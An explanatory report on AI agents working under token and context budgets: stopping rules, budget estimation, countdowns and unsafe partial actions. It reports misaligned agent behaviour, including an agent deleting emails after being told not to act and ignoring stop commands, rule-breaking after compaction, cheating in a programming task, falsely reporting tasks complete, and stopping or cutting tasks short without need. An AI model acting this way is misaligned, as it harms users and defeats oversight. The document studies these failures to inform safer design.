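Most of the saving came from the cap. The confidence and stability checks saved a further 5.5 per cent of the cost of a full run but lowered accuracy by about 0.28 points. By the same arithmetic, they are worth using only if a mistake costs less than about 20 full runs, or 9 cents at the average price. The checks made the policy significantly more expensive than the fixed cap in 9 of the 35 combinations of model and test, and significantly cheaper in 14.

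The best of several stopping rules ended only 27 per cent of runs, while 38 per cent reached the cap and 35 per cent finished naturally. The rules had the largest effect on GPQA-Diamond, where they cut cost by 21 percentage points more than the fixed cap did. They also lowered accuracy there by 2.6 points, compared with 0.8 for the cap, even though their settings had kept the loss within the 1-point limit on the questions used to choose them. Settings that stay within the limit on sample questions may therefore exceed it on new ones.

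Running a cheaper model alone at low effort may be a simpler option for developers. GPT-6 Luna, run this way, cost less than every pairing of the seven models with Jev at a cap of 1,500 tokens, and was at least as accurate in 18 of 28 comparisons. An early-exit method can easily cost less than full runs, so it should also be compared with a cheaper model and a lower effort setting.

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) compared a learned stopping rule with a fixed budget on four models and five tests, and neither was better in every case. The paper sets a limit on one kind of harm, the share of all questions that a model would answer correctly with full reasoning but not if it stopped early. A statistical procedure uses sample questions to select the settings that meet this limit, and the operator uses the one that needs the least compute.

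With a risk limit of 5 per cent, the learned rule's token saving on mathematics with Qwen3 models was 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points larger than the fixed budget's. Accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points lower than with full reasoning. The extra saving on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, was smaller on average. In 8 of 15 settings, changing the risk limit changed which method used fewer tokens, so an operator has to decide how much risk to accept before choosing a method.

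Wang and colleagues calculated their savings from recorded traces, without stopping any runs. Dong and colleagues also measured response times on a running server, where the average time for Qwen3-8B fell in proportion to the number of tokens.

### Testing the signals

A confidence threshold works as intended only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. If answers given with 95 per cent confidence are right only 80 per cent of the time, a developer who sets the threshold at 95 per cent accepts four times as many mistakes as planned.

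*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) examines this problem in Qwen3 models, which tend to be overconfident in their trial answers. DEER therefore also requires these models to produce the marker that closes their trace after giving a trial answer. On MATH-500, using the closing marker alone gave higher accuracy than using confidence alone. The model learned in training when to produce that marker, so the marker may carry information about the answer's correctness that the answer's token probabilities lack.

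Entropy has had a more demanding test. Zhao (2026) reported that a model's answer is more likely to be right if entropy falls at every step of its reasoning, and that the total size of the fall doesn't matter. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) ran a preregistered replication on all of GSM8K and MATH-500 with four open models.

The software cuts a trace after each step and has the model finish it five times, using up to 150 tokens each time. If p_a is the share of the five completions that give answer a, the entropy after step k is

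H_k = −Σ p_a · ln p_a

Entropy is 0 if all five agree, 0.50 if one differs from the other four, and 1.61 if all five differ.

As Zhao found, the three models without special training in long reasoning gave more accurate answers when entropy never rose, by 7.5 to 27.5 percentage points depending on the model and test. Zhao's other result, that the total fall in entropy has almost no correlation with a correct answer, held only in some settings. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation was −0.02 on GSM8K, close to Zhao's result, but 0.41 on MATH-500.

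These results also show how a system would perform if it answered only when entropy never rose. Using Qwen2.5-7B, it would answer 56 per cent of GSM8K problems and get 88.8 per cent of those right, compared with 84.6 per cent overall. On MATH-500, it would answer 15 per cent of the problems and get 74.0 per cent of those right, compared with 50.5 per cent overall. The signal helps predict which answers are right, but on MATH-500, the harder test, the system would decline most problems and still get about a quarter of its answers wrong.

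The entropy at the last step is a simpler measure, and it ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the pattern of falls did in all eight combinations of model and test. Cochran had not registered this comparison in advance, and part of the advantage arose because the same five completions supplied both the entropy and the answer. In a follow-up run on MATH-500, Cochran scored the answer from the original trace instead. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had lower final entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 77 to 70 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

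The fourth model, a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, is the closest to current reasoning models, and the yes-or-no signal was almost useless for it. Entropy rose at least once in all but 17 of 1,319 GSM8K traces and all but 3 of 500 MATH-500 traces. A long trace has more steps at which entropy can rise. Counting the rises still helped to predict whether the answer was right.

The setup may also have disadvantaged this model, which solved only 34 per cent of the GSM8K problems. Cochran attributes the low score to the limit of 600 tokens per trace, but in a preliminary sample that limit cut off only about 13 per cent of the model's GSM8K traces. The 150-token completions may have been too short as well.

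Measuring entropy this way uses more tokens than stopping a short trace early would save. Zhao's method uses roughly 1,500 tokens per question, while Qwen2.5-7B's typical trace on MATH-500 was about 470 tokens long. The method is better suited to deciding whether to trust an answer than to saving tokens.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption behind early exit more directly in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*. They cut short a distilled R1 model's reasoning traces on MATH-500 and made it answer. Given the first 75 per cent of each trace, the model kept over 90 per cent of its originally correct answers. It kept about three quarters of them when given half the trace, and nearly half when given a quarter. Some originally wrong answers also became right, and the share corrected grew as the traces got shorter.

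Han and colleagues conclude that later steps contribute little to correctness, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that cutting traces in half loses about a quarter of the correct answers. Cutting also corrects some wrong answers, but these corrections can't make up for the loss if the model was accurate to begin with. If it had solved 450 of the 500 problems, cutting every trace in half would lose about 112 correct answers, and correcting all 50 wrong ones would still leave it with only 388.

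Some of the corrections may also be luck, because a model that answers the same question twice can be wrong once and right once. A fair test would compare the correction rate with the rate from running the full reasoning again. Even where a longer trace leads the model away from a right answer, a stopping rule can help only if it identifies the traces where this happens.

### Why a stable, confident answer can still be wrong

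Agreement between provisional answers is weaker evidence of correctness than it appears, because the answers aren't independent. Five completions of the same trace all start from the same text, so if the model made a mistake in the trace, such as misreading the question or dropping a minus sign, all five are likely to repeat it. Successive checks have the same problem, since an answer may stay the same from 1,500 to 2,000 tokens only because the model has not revisited the step where it went wrong.

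The answer can also be stable because the agent hasn't yet reached the decisive fact. Suppose the shop's agent reaches the photo at 1,800 tokens and the signature at 2,800, and the software checks its answer every 500 tokens. At 2,000 and 2,500 tokens, the agent would approve the refund, which is reasonable given the evidence it has read. A rule that requires high confidence and two matching answers would stop the trace at 2,500 tokens, before the agent reaches the signature.

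Better calibration alone would not prevent this. If the agent is 90 per cent confident and perfectly calibrated, one in ten such refunds is still a mistake, because a later entry in the tracking record would have changed the decision. The 90 per cent applies to all the cases that look the same up to the photo, and the agent can tell whether this customer's refund is one of the mistakes only by reading the rest of the record.

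The shop can therefore add a condition that does not depend on confidence. Its software can count the entries in the tracking record and log which ones the agent has opened, so it can block an early exit until the agent has opened them all. This works for documents because the software can count them, but in a mathematics problem the missing piece may be an idea the model has not had yet, and the software has no list of ideas to check.

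## Do agents know when they are running out of budget?

Agents only partly know when they are running out of budget. The software around an agent can show it how many tokens it has left, but the agent must estimate how many more the task needs, and in tests that estimate is usually too low. Agents therefore tend to keep working on tasks they can't finish within budget. Some have also ended their work early with plenty of budget left.

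Let B be the budget, C the tokens used so far and R the tokens the task still needs. The agent can finish if

R ≤ B − C

Software can count the tokens left, B − C, exactly, but nobody knows how many the agent needs to finish, R, until the task is over. Suppose the online shop gives its agent 100 disputes and 300,000 tokens, and the agent has 180,000 left after 40 disputes. Whether that is enough depends on how many tokens the other 60 disputes need, and the agent hasn't opened them yet.

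### Asking agents what a task will still cost

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested how well agents estimate R. They used five models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B) and four tasks:

- Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, with a budget of 2,500 tokens. The agent cannot pull a box back, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.
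- Search-R1 poses questions that may take several searches to answer, with a budget of 3,500 tokens.
- SWE-bench asks the agent to fix reported bugs in real software projects, in at most 160 turns.
- Warehouse simulates an electronics distributor, using real sales data, with limits on money, time and storage space.

Each agent first worked through a task while the software recorded every step. The researchers then replayed the record up to a given step, added a summary of what the agent had used so far, and asked the same model whether it could still finish within the budget. The model answered with either a range for how much more it would need or "impossible". The researchers repeated this for every step except the last, but only for a sample of steps on the long SWE-bench runs. They asked after the run so that the estimates didn't use up the agent's budget. Because the model was always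 shown its past usage, the test measures only how well it estimates its remaining usage.

For runs that ended in success, a range from L to H earns the score

S = max(0, 1 − (H − L)/R) if L ≤ R ≤ H, and S = 0 otherwise

A range scores only if it contains the number of tokens the task still needs, and narrower ranges score higher. If a task needs another 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7 and a range of 600 to 1,100 scores 0.5. A range of 300 to 900 scores zero because it doesn't include 1,000, and a range of 500 to 1,500 scores zero because its width equals the 1,000 tokens needed. Answering "impossible" on a run that succeeded also scores zero.

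This is a strict measure. An operator deciding whether to let an agent continue mostly needs to know the upper end of the range. If 2,000 tokens are left, "between 500 and 1,500" is a useful answer even though it earns no points.

### Estimates that are too low and alarms that come late

When the models' token ranges missed, they were usually too low, both early and late in the runs, for all 20 combinations of model and task. Gemini and Qwen were the most optimistic, and the two Claude models were closest to balanced. Garikaparthi found that models tend to overestimate how long their own tasks will take, so an agent may overestimate the time a job needs while underestimating the tokens.

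The ranges also usually missed the true cost. On SWE-bench, the share that contained it varied from 6.5 per cent for Qwen to 44.3 per cent for GPT-5.2. The highest share on any task was 50.2 per cent, for Gemini on Warehouse.

Models that did well at a task didn't always estimate their budgets well. Opus answered the most Search-R1 questions correctly (75.8 per cent), but only 23.1 per cent of its ranges contained the actual value, compared with 36.5 per cent of Sonnet's. On SWE-bench, Opus fixed the most bugs, Gemini was best at predicting success or failure, and GPT-5.2 gave the most reliable ranges. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between completing tasks and estimating budgets. That figure can include at most 15 combinations, because Warehouse has no success rate, and 15 is too few to tell how strong the relationship is.

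Seeing more of a run did not reliably help either. The researchers scored how well each model distinguished successful runs from failing ones, giving both kinds equal weight. On Sokoban, Gemini scored 40.0 per cent at the first step and 61.9 per cent over all steps. On SWE-bench, Qwen's score was lower over all steps (35.1 per cent) than at the first step (47.6 per cent).

The models were also slow to predict failure. On runs that failed, they still predicted success more than 70 per cent of the time after 60 per cent of the budget had been used. Their predictions shifted sharply towards failure only in the last fifth of the run.

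Some of this lateness is apparent only in hindsight. Opus fixed 72 per cent of the SWE-bench bugs, so a run that is 60 per cent through its budget may still be more likely to succeed than fail. "Feasible" is then the best one-word answer, although it will turn out wrong on every run that fails. But hindsight doesn't explain Qwen's results on Sokoban. Qwen failed 119 of 128 puzzles, so a rule that always predicted failure would have been right 93 per cent of the time, yet Qwen answered "impossible" at some point in only 33 of them.

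For repetitive work, simple arithmetic can do nearly as well as the agent. On Warehouse, the researchers compared the agents' estimates with a straight-line forecast,

R ≈ (C/k) · T − C

where C is the amount used after k of T steps. The agents were usually better at forecasting storage, especially early on, but for money the straight line was often about as good. The shop's software could make the same forecast for its disputes. If 40 of them have used 120,000 tokens, the other 60 should need about 180,000, which is all the agent has left. A few long disputes would be enough to exhaust the budget.

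### Stopping when the agent answers "impossible"

Even a late warning can save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of ending each run the first time the agent answered "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens used on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

The four tasks contributed very unequally to that result. The table below gives the published counts, summed over all five models. A false alarm is an answer of "impossible" at a step of a run that could still succeed.

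| Task | Failed runs with at least one "impossible" | False alarms | Tokens saved on failed runs, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41 of 251 | 2 | 0–19% |
| Sokoban | 172 of 398 | 15 | 11–48% |
| SWE-bench | 44 of 125 | 0 | 7–51% |
| Warehouse | 293 of 320 | 545 | 42–91% |

On the three tasks with token budgets, the agents raised almost no false alarms but missed about two thirds of the failures. An operator could therefore safely act on a warning of "impossible" on these tasks, but could infer little from its absence. On SWE-bench, for example, Sonnet raised the alarm in 8 of its 20 failed runs. Stopping runs at that point would have saved 45 per cent of the tokens spent on failures without ending any run that succeeded.

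The Warehouse task produced the largest savings and 97 per cent of the false alarms. GPT-5.2 raised 176 false alarms across 64 Warehouse runs that could meet their targets. Each run had ten estimates, so at least 18 runs must have had a false alarm. The stopping rule would have ended those runs, more than a quarter of the achievable ones, though the loss looks small when averaged over all four tasks.

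Warehouse is also the least natural of the four tests. The simulation has no clear success or failure, so the researchers added a cash target and a set of limits to each recorded run afterwards and made half of the targets unreachable. The agent was judging whether the added target suited a finished run, which is a different skill from noticing that its own work is going badly.

The published savings don't count the tokens spent on the estimates themselves. On Sokoban, one estimate could use up to 800 tokens, a third of the budget for the whole puzzle, so checking at every step could easily use more tokens than it saves. Checking makes more sense on long coding runs, about once every 20 turns. The models made their estimates with reasoning off or set low, and stronger models have been released since, so current agents with time to reason may do better.

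### What training improved

Lin and colleagues then tried to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to make better estimates, using a simpler version of Sokoban with one box. They first showed it 794 situations with the correct answers. Its accuracy at telling feasible puzzles from impossible ones rose from 25.5 per cent to about 90 per cent, on a test where guessing would score 50 per cent. They conclude that the model already had this ability and needed only to learn how to express it. The improvement alone doesn't establish this, because the examples could also have taught the model something new, such as how many tokens a hopeless puzzle has typically used by a given step.

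The model's estimated ranges improved more slowly. Before training, they contained the amount actually used 10.5 per cent of the time. After training on examples and then reinforcement learning, they contained it 47 per cent of the time, and the middle of the range was typically off by 28 per cent.

The researchers describe 47 per cent as a cap, but the figure depends on how wide the ranges may be. When the training examples used ranges of 500 tokens either side of the true cost, 85 to 90 per cent of the model's ranges contained the true cost. However, a range 1,000 tokens wide isn't very informative in a puzzle with a total budget of 2,500 tokens. The cap also applies only to Sokoban. After training on the other tasks, the same model reached 57 per cent on Search-R1 and 78 per cent for money on Warehouse, but on SWE-bench it learned to give no usable ranges.

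Reinforcement learning without the examples failed completely because the reward led the model to always answer "impossible". A correct "impossible" earned 0.2 points and a correct range earned up to 1.8, but the untrained model got so few ranges right that its answers averaged 0.02 points. Always answering "impossible" averaged 0.1 points because it was correct on half of the puzzles.

Little of the skill carried over to other tasks. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept 17 to 36 per cent of the reward they had earned on the first. A company that wants reliable estimates from its coding agent would probably have to train it on records of its own coding tasks.

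### Agents that could check their budget and still ran out

*BAGEN* asked agents for estimates but did not let them act on them. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a real budget to manage. Each agent received between 2.6 and 5.6 million items and a simple question to answer about each one, such as how well a product matches a shopper's search. Asking Claude Opus 5 the product question separately for every item would have cost about $17,000. The agent had 10 hours and 5 million tokens, so it had to find a more efficient method, such as writing a program or training a small model. Output tokens counted double toward the limit, and repeated input tokens counted a tenth.

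The agents could check their remaining time and tokens at any time. Their instructions told them to do so regularly and warned that the run would stop when either ran out. Even so, 21 of 60 runs hit the token limit, and 8 of these ended without the required answer file. Four of the eight were runs by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those four, a summary of the model's reasoning mentions "keeping an eye on the budget". The agent then started a script that sent thousands of items to the model one after another, and the budget ran out soon afterwards.

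An agent can check its remaining budget only between actions, so a script can use up everything before the next check. The agent in this case needed to estimate how much of the budget the script would use, or to set a limit inside the script. It could also have written a crude answer for every item at the start and improved the file later, as an anytime algorithm would. A run that ended without a file got the same score as a run whose file was full of uninformative answers.

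To see how much the limit had lowered scores, Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs with the same stated budget but let them continue after it ran out. Some scores rose greatly. On a test of detecting AI-written text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 0.500 to 0.800 and Opus 5 from 0.713 to 0.929. The Opus figures are averages of two runs. One of the original runs scored 0.925, so the other must have scored about 0.5, and nearly all of the improvement came from replacing that run, which had produced nothing useful.

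Including the reruns changed little overall. Sonthalia and colleagues compared each run with the same model's accuracy when it answers items one by one. With the limit enforced, 48 of the 60 runs fell clearly short of that accuracy, compared with 47 when the reruns were included. The reruns started from scratch, so some of the individual changes are due to luck. Running out of tokens ruined a few runs, but most of the weak results had other causes.

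One agent, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, stopped with about 4.95 million tokens unspent, almost its whole budget. When it opened the file of products, the tool displayed the first 49 lines, along with a note that the output was capped and how to see more. The agent concluded that there were only 49 products, wrote 49 answers and marked the task complete, leaving millions of products unprocessed.

Like the shop's agent when it stops at the delivery photo, this agent wrongly estimated R as zero, because it didn't know that the rest of the file existed. A countdown could not have corrected the estimate, but a program that compared the number of answers with the number of items would have caught the error.

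### How a countdown works

Anthropic's task budgets show the model how many tokens it has left (B − C). The server inserts this figure into the conversation and updates it as the model writes and reads tool results. An agent's software usually resends the whole conversation with every request, but the server counts each part only once. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's guide, only the model can see the countdown, so developers who want to follow it have to keep their own tally.

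That tally can make the countdown wrong. Developers may send the server their own figure for the remaining tokens, which is useful after compaction. If they subtract past usage from that figure and also resend the full history, the server subtracts the same tokens again. In the earlier example of a security audit, the agent had used 11,800 of its 100,000 tokens after two requests, so it had 88,200 left. With this error, it would see 76,400. The countdown would reach zero with half of the budget unspent, and the agent would wrap up too early.

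A correct countdown can also change how the agent works. In the June guide, Anthropic warned that Claude may decline a task, cut it down, or stop early with a partial result if the budget is far too small, such as 20,000 tokens (the smallest budget Anthropic accepts) for a coding task that takes several hours. Anthropic advised developers who see unexpected refusals to raise the budget before changing anything else. The November 2026 version no longer includes this warning, but that doesn't show that the behaviour has stopped. Neither version gives figures for how often it happens.

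Declining a task can be the right decision when R is clearly larger than B − C, because the operator is better off knowing this before the agent starts. Reducing the task is riskier, because a report on 10 files out of 50 may look like a full audit unless the agent states what it left out.

The remedy in both versions is for developers to run a sample of typical tasks without a budget, record how many tokens each one uses, and start with a budget that would cover 99 per cent of them. For the shop, this could matter most at the end of a batch, because Claude reasons less as its task budget runs down and the last disputes would get the least thought, however difficult they were.

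### Rushing with room to spare

The best-known case of an agent misjudging how much context it has left involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in autumn 2025. *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) reported that the model raised the overall test scores of Devin, Cognition's coding agent, by 12 per cent. According to *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025), Cognition also noticed that the model summarised its work and made quicker decisions as it approached the limit of its context window. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even when it had ample space. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low.

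Cognition called this "context anxiety" and worked around it by enabling a version of the model with a 1-million-token window but capping use at 200,000 tokens, no more than the model could use before. Because it appeared to have plenty of room, the model went back to working normally.

Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its experiments with long coding tasks. Compaction was not enough to stop Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. Anthropic had to clear the context and start a fresh agent with written notes on the state of the work. This solved the problem but made the runs slower, more complicated and more expensive.

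Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the server gives Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 the size of the context window at the start and the remaining space after every tool call. No other Claude model gets these automatic updates. Sonnet 4.5's low estimates are puzzling because it regularly received the right number. The frequent reminders of the limit may have encouraged it to hurry.

The behavior of later models fits that explanation. Claude Opus 4.5, which does not receive the updates, largely stopped wrapping up early, and Anthropic could drop the fresh starts. But Opus 4.5 was also more capable, so the lack of updates may not be the reason. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, written for a model from June 2026. In very long sessions, Fable 5 rarely suggests a new session, offers to hand over its work or cuts back its planned work. The most common trigger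 is software that shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens.

Anthropic therefore advises developers to hide such counts where they can, or else to add a reassurance that begins "You have ample context remaining." This advice suits runs in which the software will compact the conversation and let the agent continue, because a countdown to the end of the context window would give the agent a false reason to stop. The advice to use task budgets, which show the agent a countdown, suits runs that really will end at zero, because the agent needs the countdown to leave its work in a usable state. The reassurance is safe only when it is true, since an agent that wrongly expects ample space has no reason to save anything before the cut-off.

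Reports on newer models are encouraging but mixed. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research says that Fable 5, left to work overnight, made real progress for eight hours, whereas earlier models lost their way within an hour. This is one customer's account in Anthropic's own marketing. In independent timing tests by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, its successor, Fable 5.1, usually stopped early on the longest requests, although it may sometimes have stopped because it had nothing left to do.

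## What is left behind when an agent stops in the middle of a task?

An agent that stops in the middle of a task can leave behind files, payments and database changes that make sense only if the rest of the task follows. A model that only answers questions leaves unfinished text when a limit cuts it off, and the reader can throw that away. Software can filter a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, as Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, but it can't take back an email or a payment. Whoever resumes the task has to work out what has already happened, and agents often make things worse when they try.

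Few systems offer a way to undo the changes an agent has made when it stops partway. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback method in only 27 of the 435 works it covers. Changes in outside systems often can't be undone at all, because the agent doesn't control those systems.

### Where the cut can fall

An agent calls a tool by writing the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. If a token cap cuts the call off mid-argument, the closing brackets are usually missing and the software rejects it. Nothing changes outside the agent, and it can write the call again. Software that repairs broken calls automatically is dangerous. Suppose the shop's agent is writing a command to delete one test customer's refunds, and the cap falls just before the part that names the customer. If the software adds the missing brackets, the command becomes valid and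 deletes every refund. Software should therefore never run a tool call from a response that hit its cap.

A partly written file is harder to notice than a missing one, because it exists and may open normally. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a test of agents that work across several devices, reports that agents often check only that a file exists or that a command returned successfully. Programmers usually avoid the problem by writing to a temporary file and renaming it once it is complete, so that an interruption leaves the old version in place.

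The third case is a sequence of changes that stops halfway. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied this in recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that agents operate by writing blocks of code. If the third call in a block fails, the first two have already taken effect. In nearly 14,000 runs, the researchers found 1,897 failed blocks that appeared to have changed something before failing. After 70.6 per cent of these failures, the agent rewrote the code and issued the same changes again.

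They then replayed a sample of 200 such cases and compared the database before the failed block, after it and at the end of the run. In 143 cases they could confirm the partial change and judge the outcome, and in 30 of these the agent's next actions did harm that it did not repair. Weighted to represent the whole collection, the rate of harm is 24.6 per cent (95 per cent interval 15.6 to 34.4). In 20 of the 30 cases, the agent repeated an earlier effect. In four it destroyed existing data, for example by emptying a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run, and in six it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

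These failures came from ordinary errors in the code, so the rate after a token limit could be different. An agent that gets an error message has a sign that something went wrong and still has its history, while an agent restarted after being cut off may have neither. On the other hand, nearly all the confirmed cases come from one shopping app, and some of the wrong orders might have happened without any interruption.

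### Requests that time out and still take effect

When an agent uses a tool to refund a shop's customer, the tool may report a time-out after 30 seconds without a reply. The service may never have received the request, may have carried it out and lost the reply, or may still be working on it. The agent sees the same message in each case. If it doesn't try again, the customer may never get the refund, but if it does, the shop may pay twice.

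Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs of simulated tasks such as charging customers and announcing software releases. When a service had carried out a request and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5 per cent of runs, because they checked before trying again. When the request was still in progress, they repeated it in 56 per cent of runs. Their check found nothing, so they sent a second request, and then both went through.

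More careful checking can't solve this problem. Suppose an agent whose first request has disappeared always completes the task within ten minutes by sending a second. If the first request is instead merely slow and takes effect after eleven minutes, the agent sees the same evidence during the first ten, so it still sends the second request and the action happens twice. Li proves this for any agent that relies only on checking, unless it knows the longest time a request can remain in progress.

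Waiting works if the delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking produced the right result in 99 per cent of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour produced the right result in only 84 per cent of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

An easier solution is an idempotency key, an identifier attached to the request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. When every service in Li's simulation accepted keys, the share of runs with a repeated action fell from 28 to 4 per cent. In the remaining cases, the agent had sent its first request without a key or had changed the key when it tried again.

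Trofimov and Novikov found no such benefit in a small trial with 17 interrupted tasks. Their agent, the open model GPT-OSS-20B, tended to give the same operation a new identifier after rewriting its code. It was weaker than most of Li's models and had the harder job of recognising an old operation in a new program. An agent restarted from scratch may not even have the old identifier. The software around the agent should therefore create and store the identifiers.

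That software also needs a way to tell which requests are repeats. Trofimov and Novikov examined a rule that treats calls with the same content as repeats. It would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 bad recoveries, depending on how strictly it compared the calls. But in 30 cases it would also have matched changes the task required, such as putting a product back into a cart the agent had emptied. An identifier based on the task and the step avoids these false matches.

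Asking the agent whether everything went well is little help, because Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the runs in which they had repeated an action. When a service offered no way to check, the strongest models usually asked a person, and they repeated the action in 13 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent when they could check and trusted the result.

### A database migration cut after step two

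Suppose the online shop stores refund amounts in dollars and wants to store them in cents. It gives an agent a migration, a planned change to a database and the software that uses it, with three steps:

1. Add a column for the currency.
2. Multiply every stored amount by 100.
3. Install a version of the payment software that reads the amounts as cents.

The agent runs out of tokens after step 2. A second agent then starts with the original instructions and no record of the first run. Step 1 fails because the column already exists. This error is evidence of an earlier run, but the agent may conclude only that the column is in place and continue. The table follows one $180 refund.

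| Moment | Stored amount | Software reads it as | Shop would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the migration | 180 | dollars | $180 |
| First agent stops after step 2 | 18,000 | dollars | $18,000 |
| Second agent repeats step 2 | 1,800,000 | dollars | $1,800,000 |
| Second agent completes step 3 | 1,800,000 | cents | $18,000 |

The second agent can now report that the migration is complete, although every refund is 100 times too large.

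The shop could have prevented this by making step 2 reversible, with the agent writing the cents into a new column and leaving the dollar column alone. If the run then stopped, the old software would still read 180 dollars and pay the right amount. Repeating the step would produce 18,000 again, because the calculation would start from the unchanged dollar amount. The agent could undo the step by deleting the new column.

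The database should also keep a checkpoint, a record of each completed step. It has to save the record and the change in a single transaction, so that either both are saved or neither is. If the agent wrote the record separately, it could be stopped after making the change but before recording it, and the second agent would treat step 2 as not done.

A database transaction can't cover step 3 because it happens in another system, so the shop's software saves an identifier such as "cents-migration-step-3" before it sends the request. If the first agent's request went through just before it was cut off, the second agent's request with the same identifier returns the earlier result instead of restarting the payment system a second time.

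With these changes, the second agent reads the checkpoints and resumes at step 3. It still has to check the data first, because customers may have requested refunds since the first agent was cut off, and those refunds have an amount in dollars but none in cents. The checkpoint correctly records that step 2 was completed, but that run did not cover any newer refunds. Step 2 is safe to repeat, so the agent runs it again just before installing the new software.

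### When compaction removes an instruction

A limit can also leave an agent running without some of its instructions. The summary that replaces the history during compaction usually keeps the goal and the progress so far, but it may leave out a rule such as "confirm before acting", which the agent doesn't need to continue.

This seems to have happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, in February 2026. Yue ran OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on a Mac mini at home. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old email in other accounts when Yue asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue told it "don't action until I tell you to".

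The agent started deleting emails. Yue's screenshot, as described by Willison (2026), shows it planning to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked what it was doing and told it three times to stop, the last time in capitals. It carried on until Yue ran to the computer and shut it down. In posts that Willison reproduces, Yue explained that the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", as Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

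Yue blames compaction, but that may not be the whole explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted the instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files but might have missed some. The loss of the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new ones, which may not have reached the model while it was running commands.

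Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with GPT-OSS-120B and simulated inboxes. They asked the agent to suggest deletions but not to act, compacted its history at 100,000 tokens and then told it to continue, without approving anything. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it deleted some afterwards in 30. The summary kept the instruction not to act in only 25 sessions, of which 2 (8 per cent) had unapproved deletions, compared with 28 of the 75 sessions (37 per cent) in which the summary lost it.

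In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found the same pattern in seven models given rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. None of the models broke a rule while it was in their context. After compaction they broke rules in 30 per cent of runs, although two of the seven hardly ever did. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 per cent of runs with its own summaries and in 53 per cent with DeepSeek's. Compaction affected company-specific rules most, since models avoid some harmful actions, such as revealing personal data, without being told.

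Estimates of how many rules survive vary widely. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models and examined real coding sessions.

| Study | Rules | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Inserted into long histories | 17% on average |
| Wang and colleagues | Already present in coding tasks | at most 29% |
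| Salle and colleagues | Three rules against cheating in a programming task | about 69% after the first compaction |
| Salle and colleagues | 269 user instructions in real coding sessions | 81% |

The lowest figure comes from a hard test, in which Wang and colleagues inserted rules that often had nothing to do with the surrounding conversation and relied mostly on open models for the summaries. The highest figure is inflated because over a third of the instructions in that test described features to build, which summaries rarely lose. The same summaries lost about 37 per cent of the instructions about what not to do or touch. That result is the closest to a case like Yue's, and it suggests that newer systems still lose such a rule about one time in three.

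The losses add up over a long run because each summary builds on the previous one. In the programming task, 0.9 of the three rules on average had disappeared after the first compaction, and 1.9 by the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 lost far fewer rules than GPT-5.3-Codex. But lost rules don't always explain bad behaviour. In these runs, cheating began before the first compaction, when the rules were still in context.

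### What the remedies cost

**Reserving budget for clean-up.** An agent should start a step only if it can afford both the step and the work of leaving things in order afterwards. If s is the number of tokens the step needs and u the number needed for clean-up after it, both must fit within the remaining budget, B − C:

s + u ≤ B − C

Suppose the migration agent has 12,000 tokens left. Step 2 needs 8,000 and restoring the old amounts would take another 5,000, for a total of 13,000, so the agent should not start. In the reversible version, u is close to zero and the agent can go ahead. Reversible steps leave more of the budget for work and make a cutoff less dangerous.

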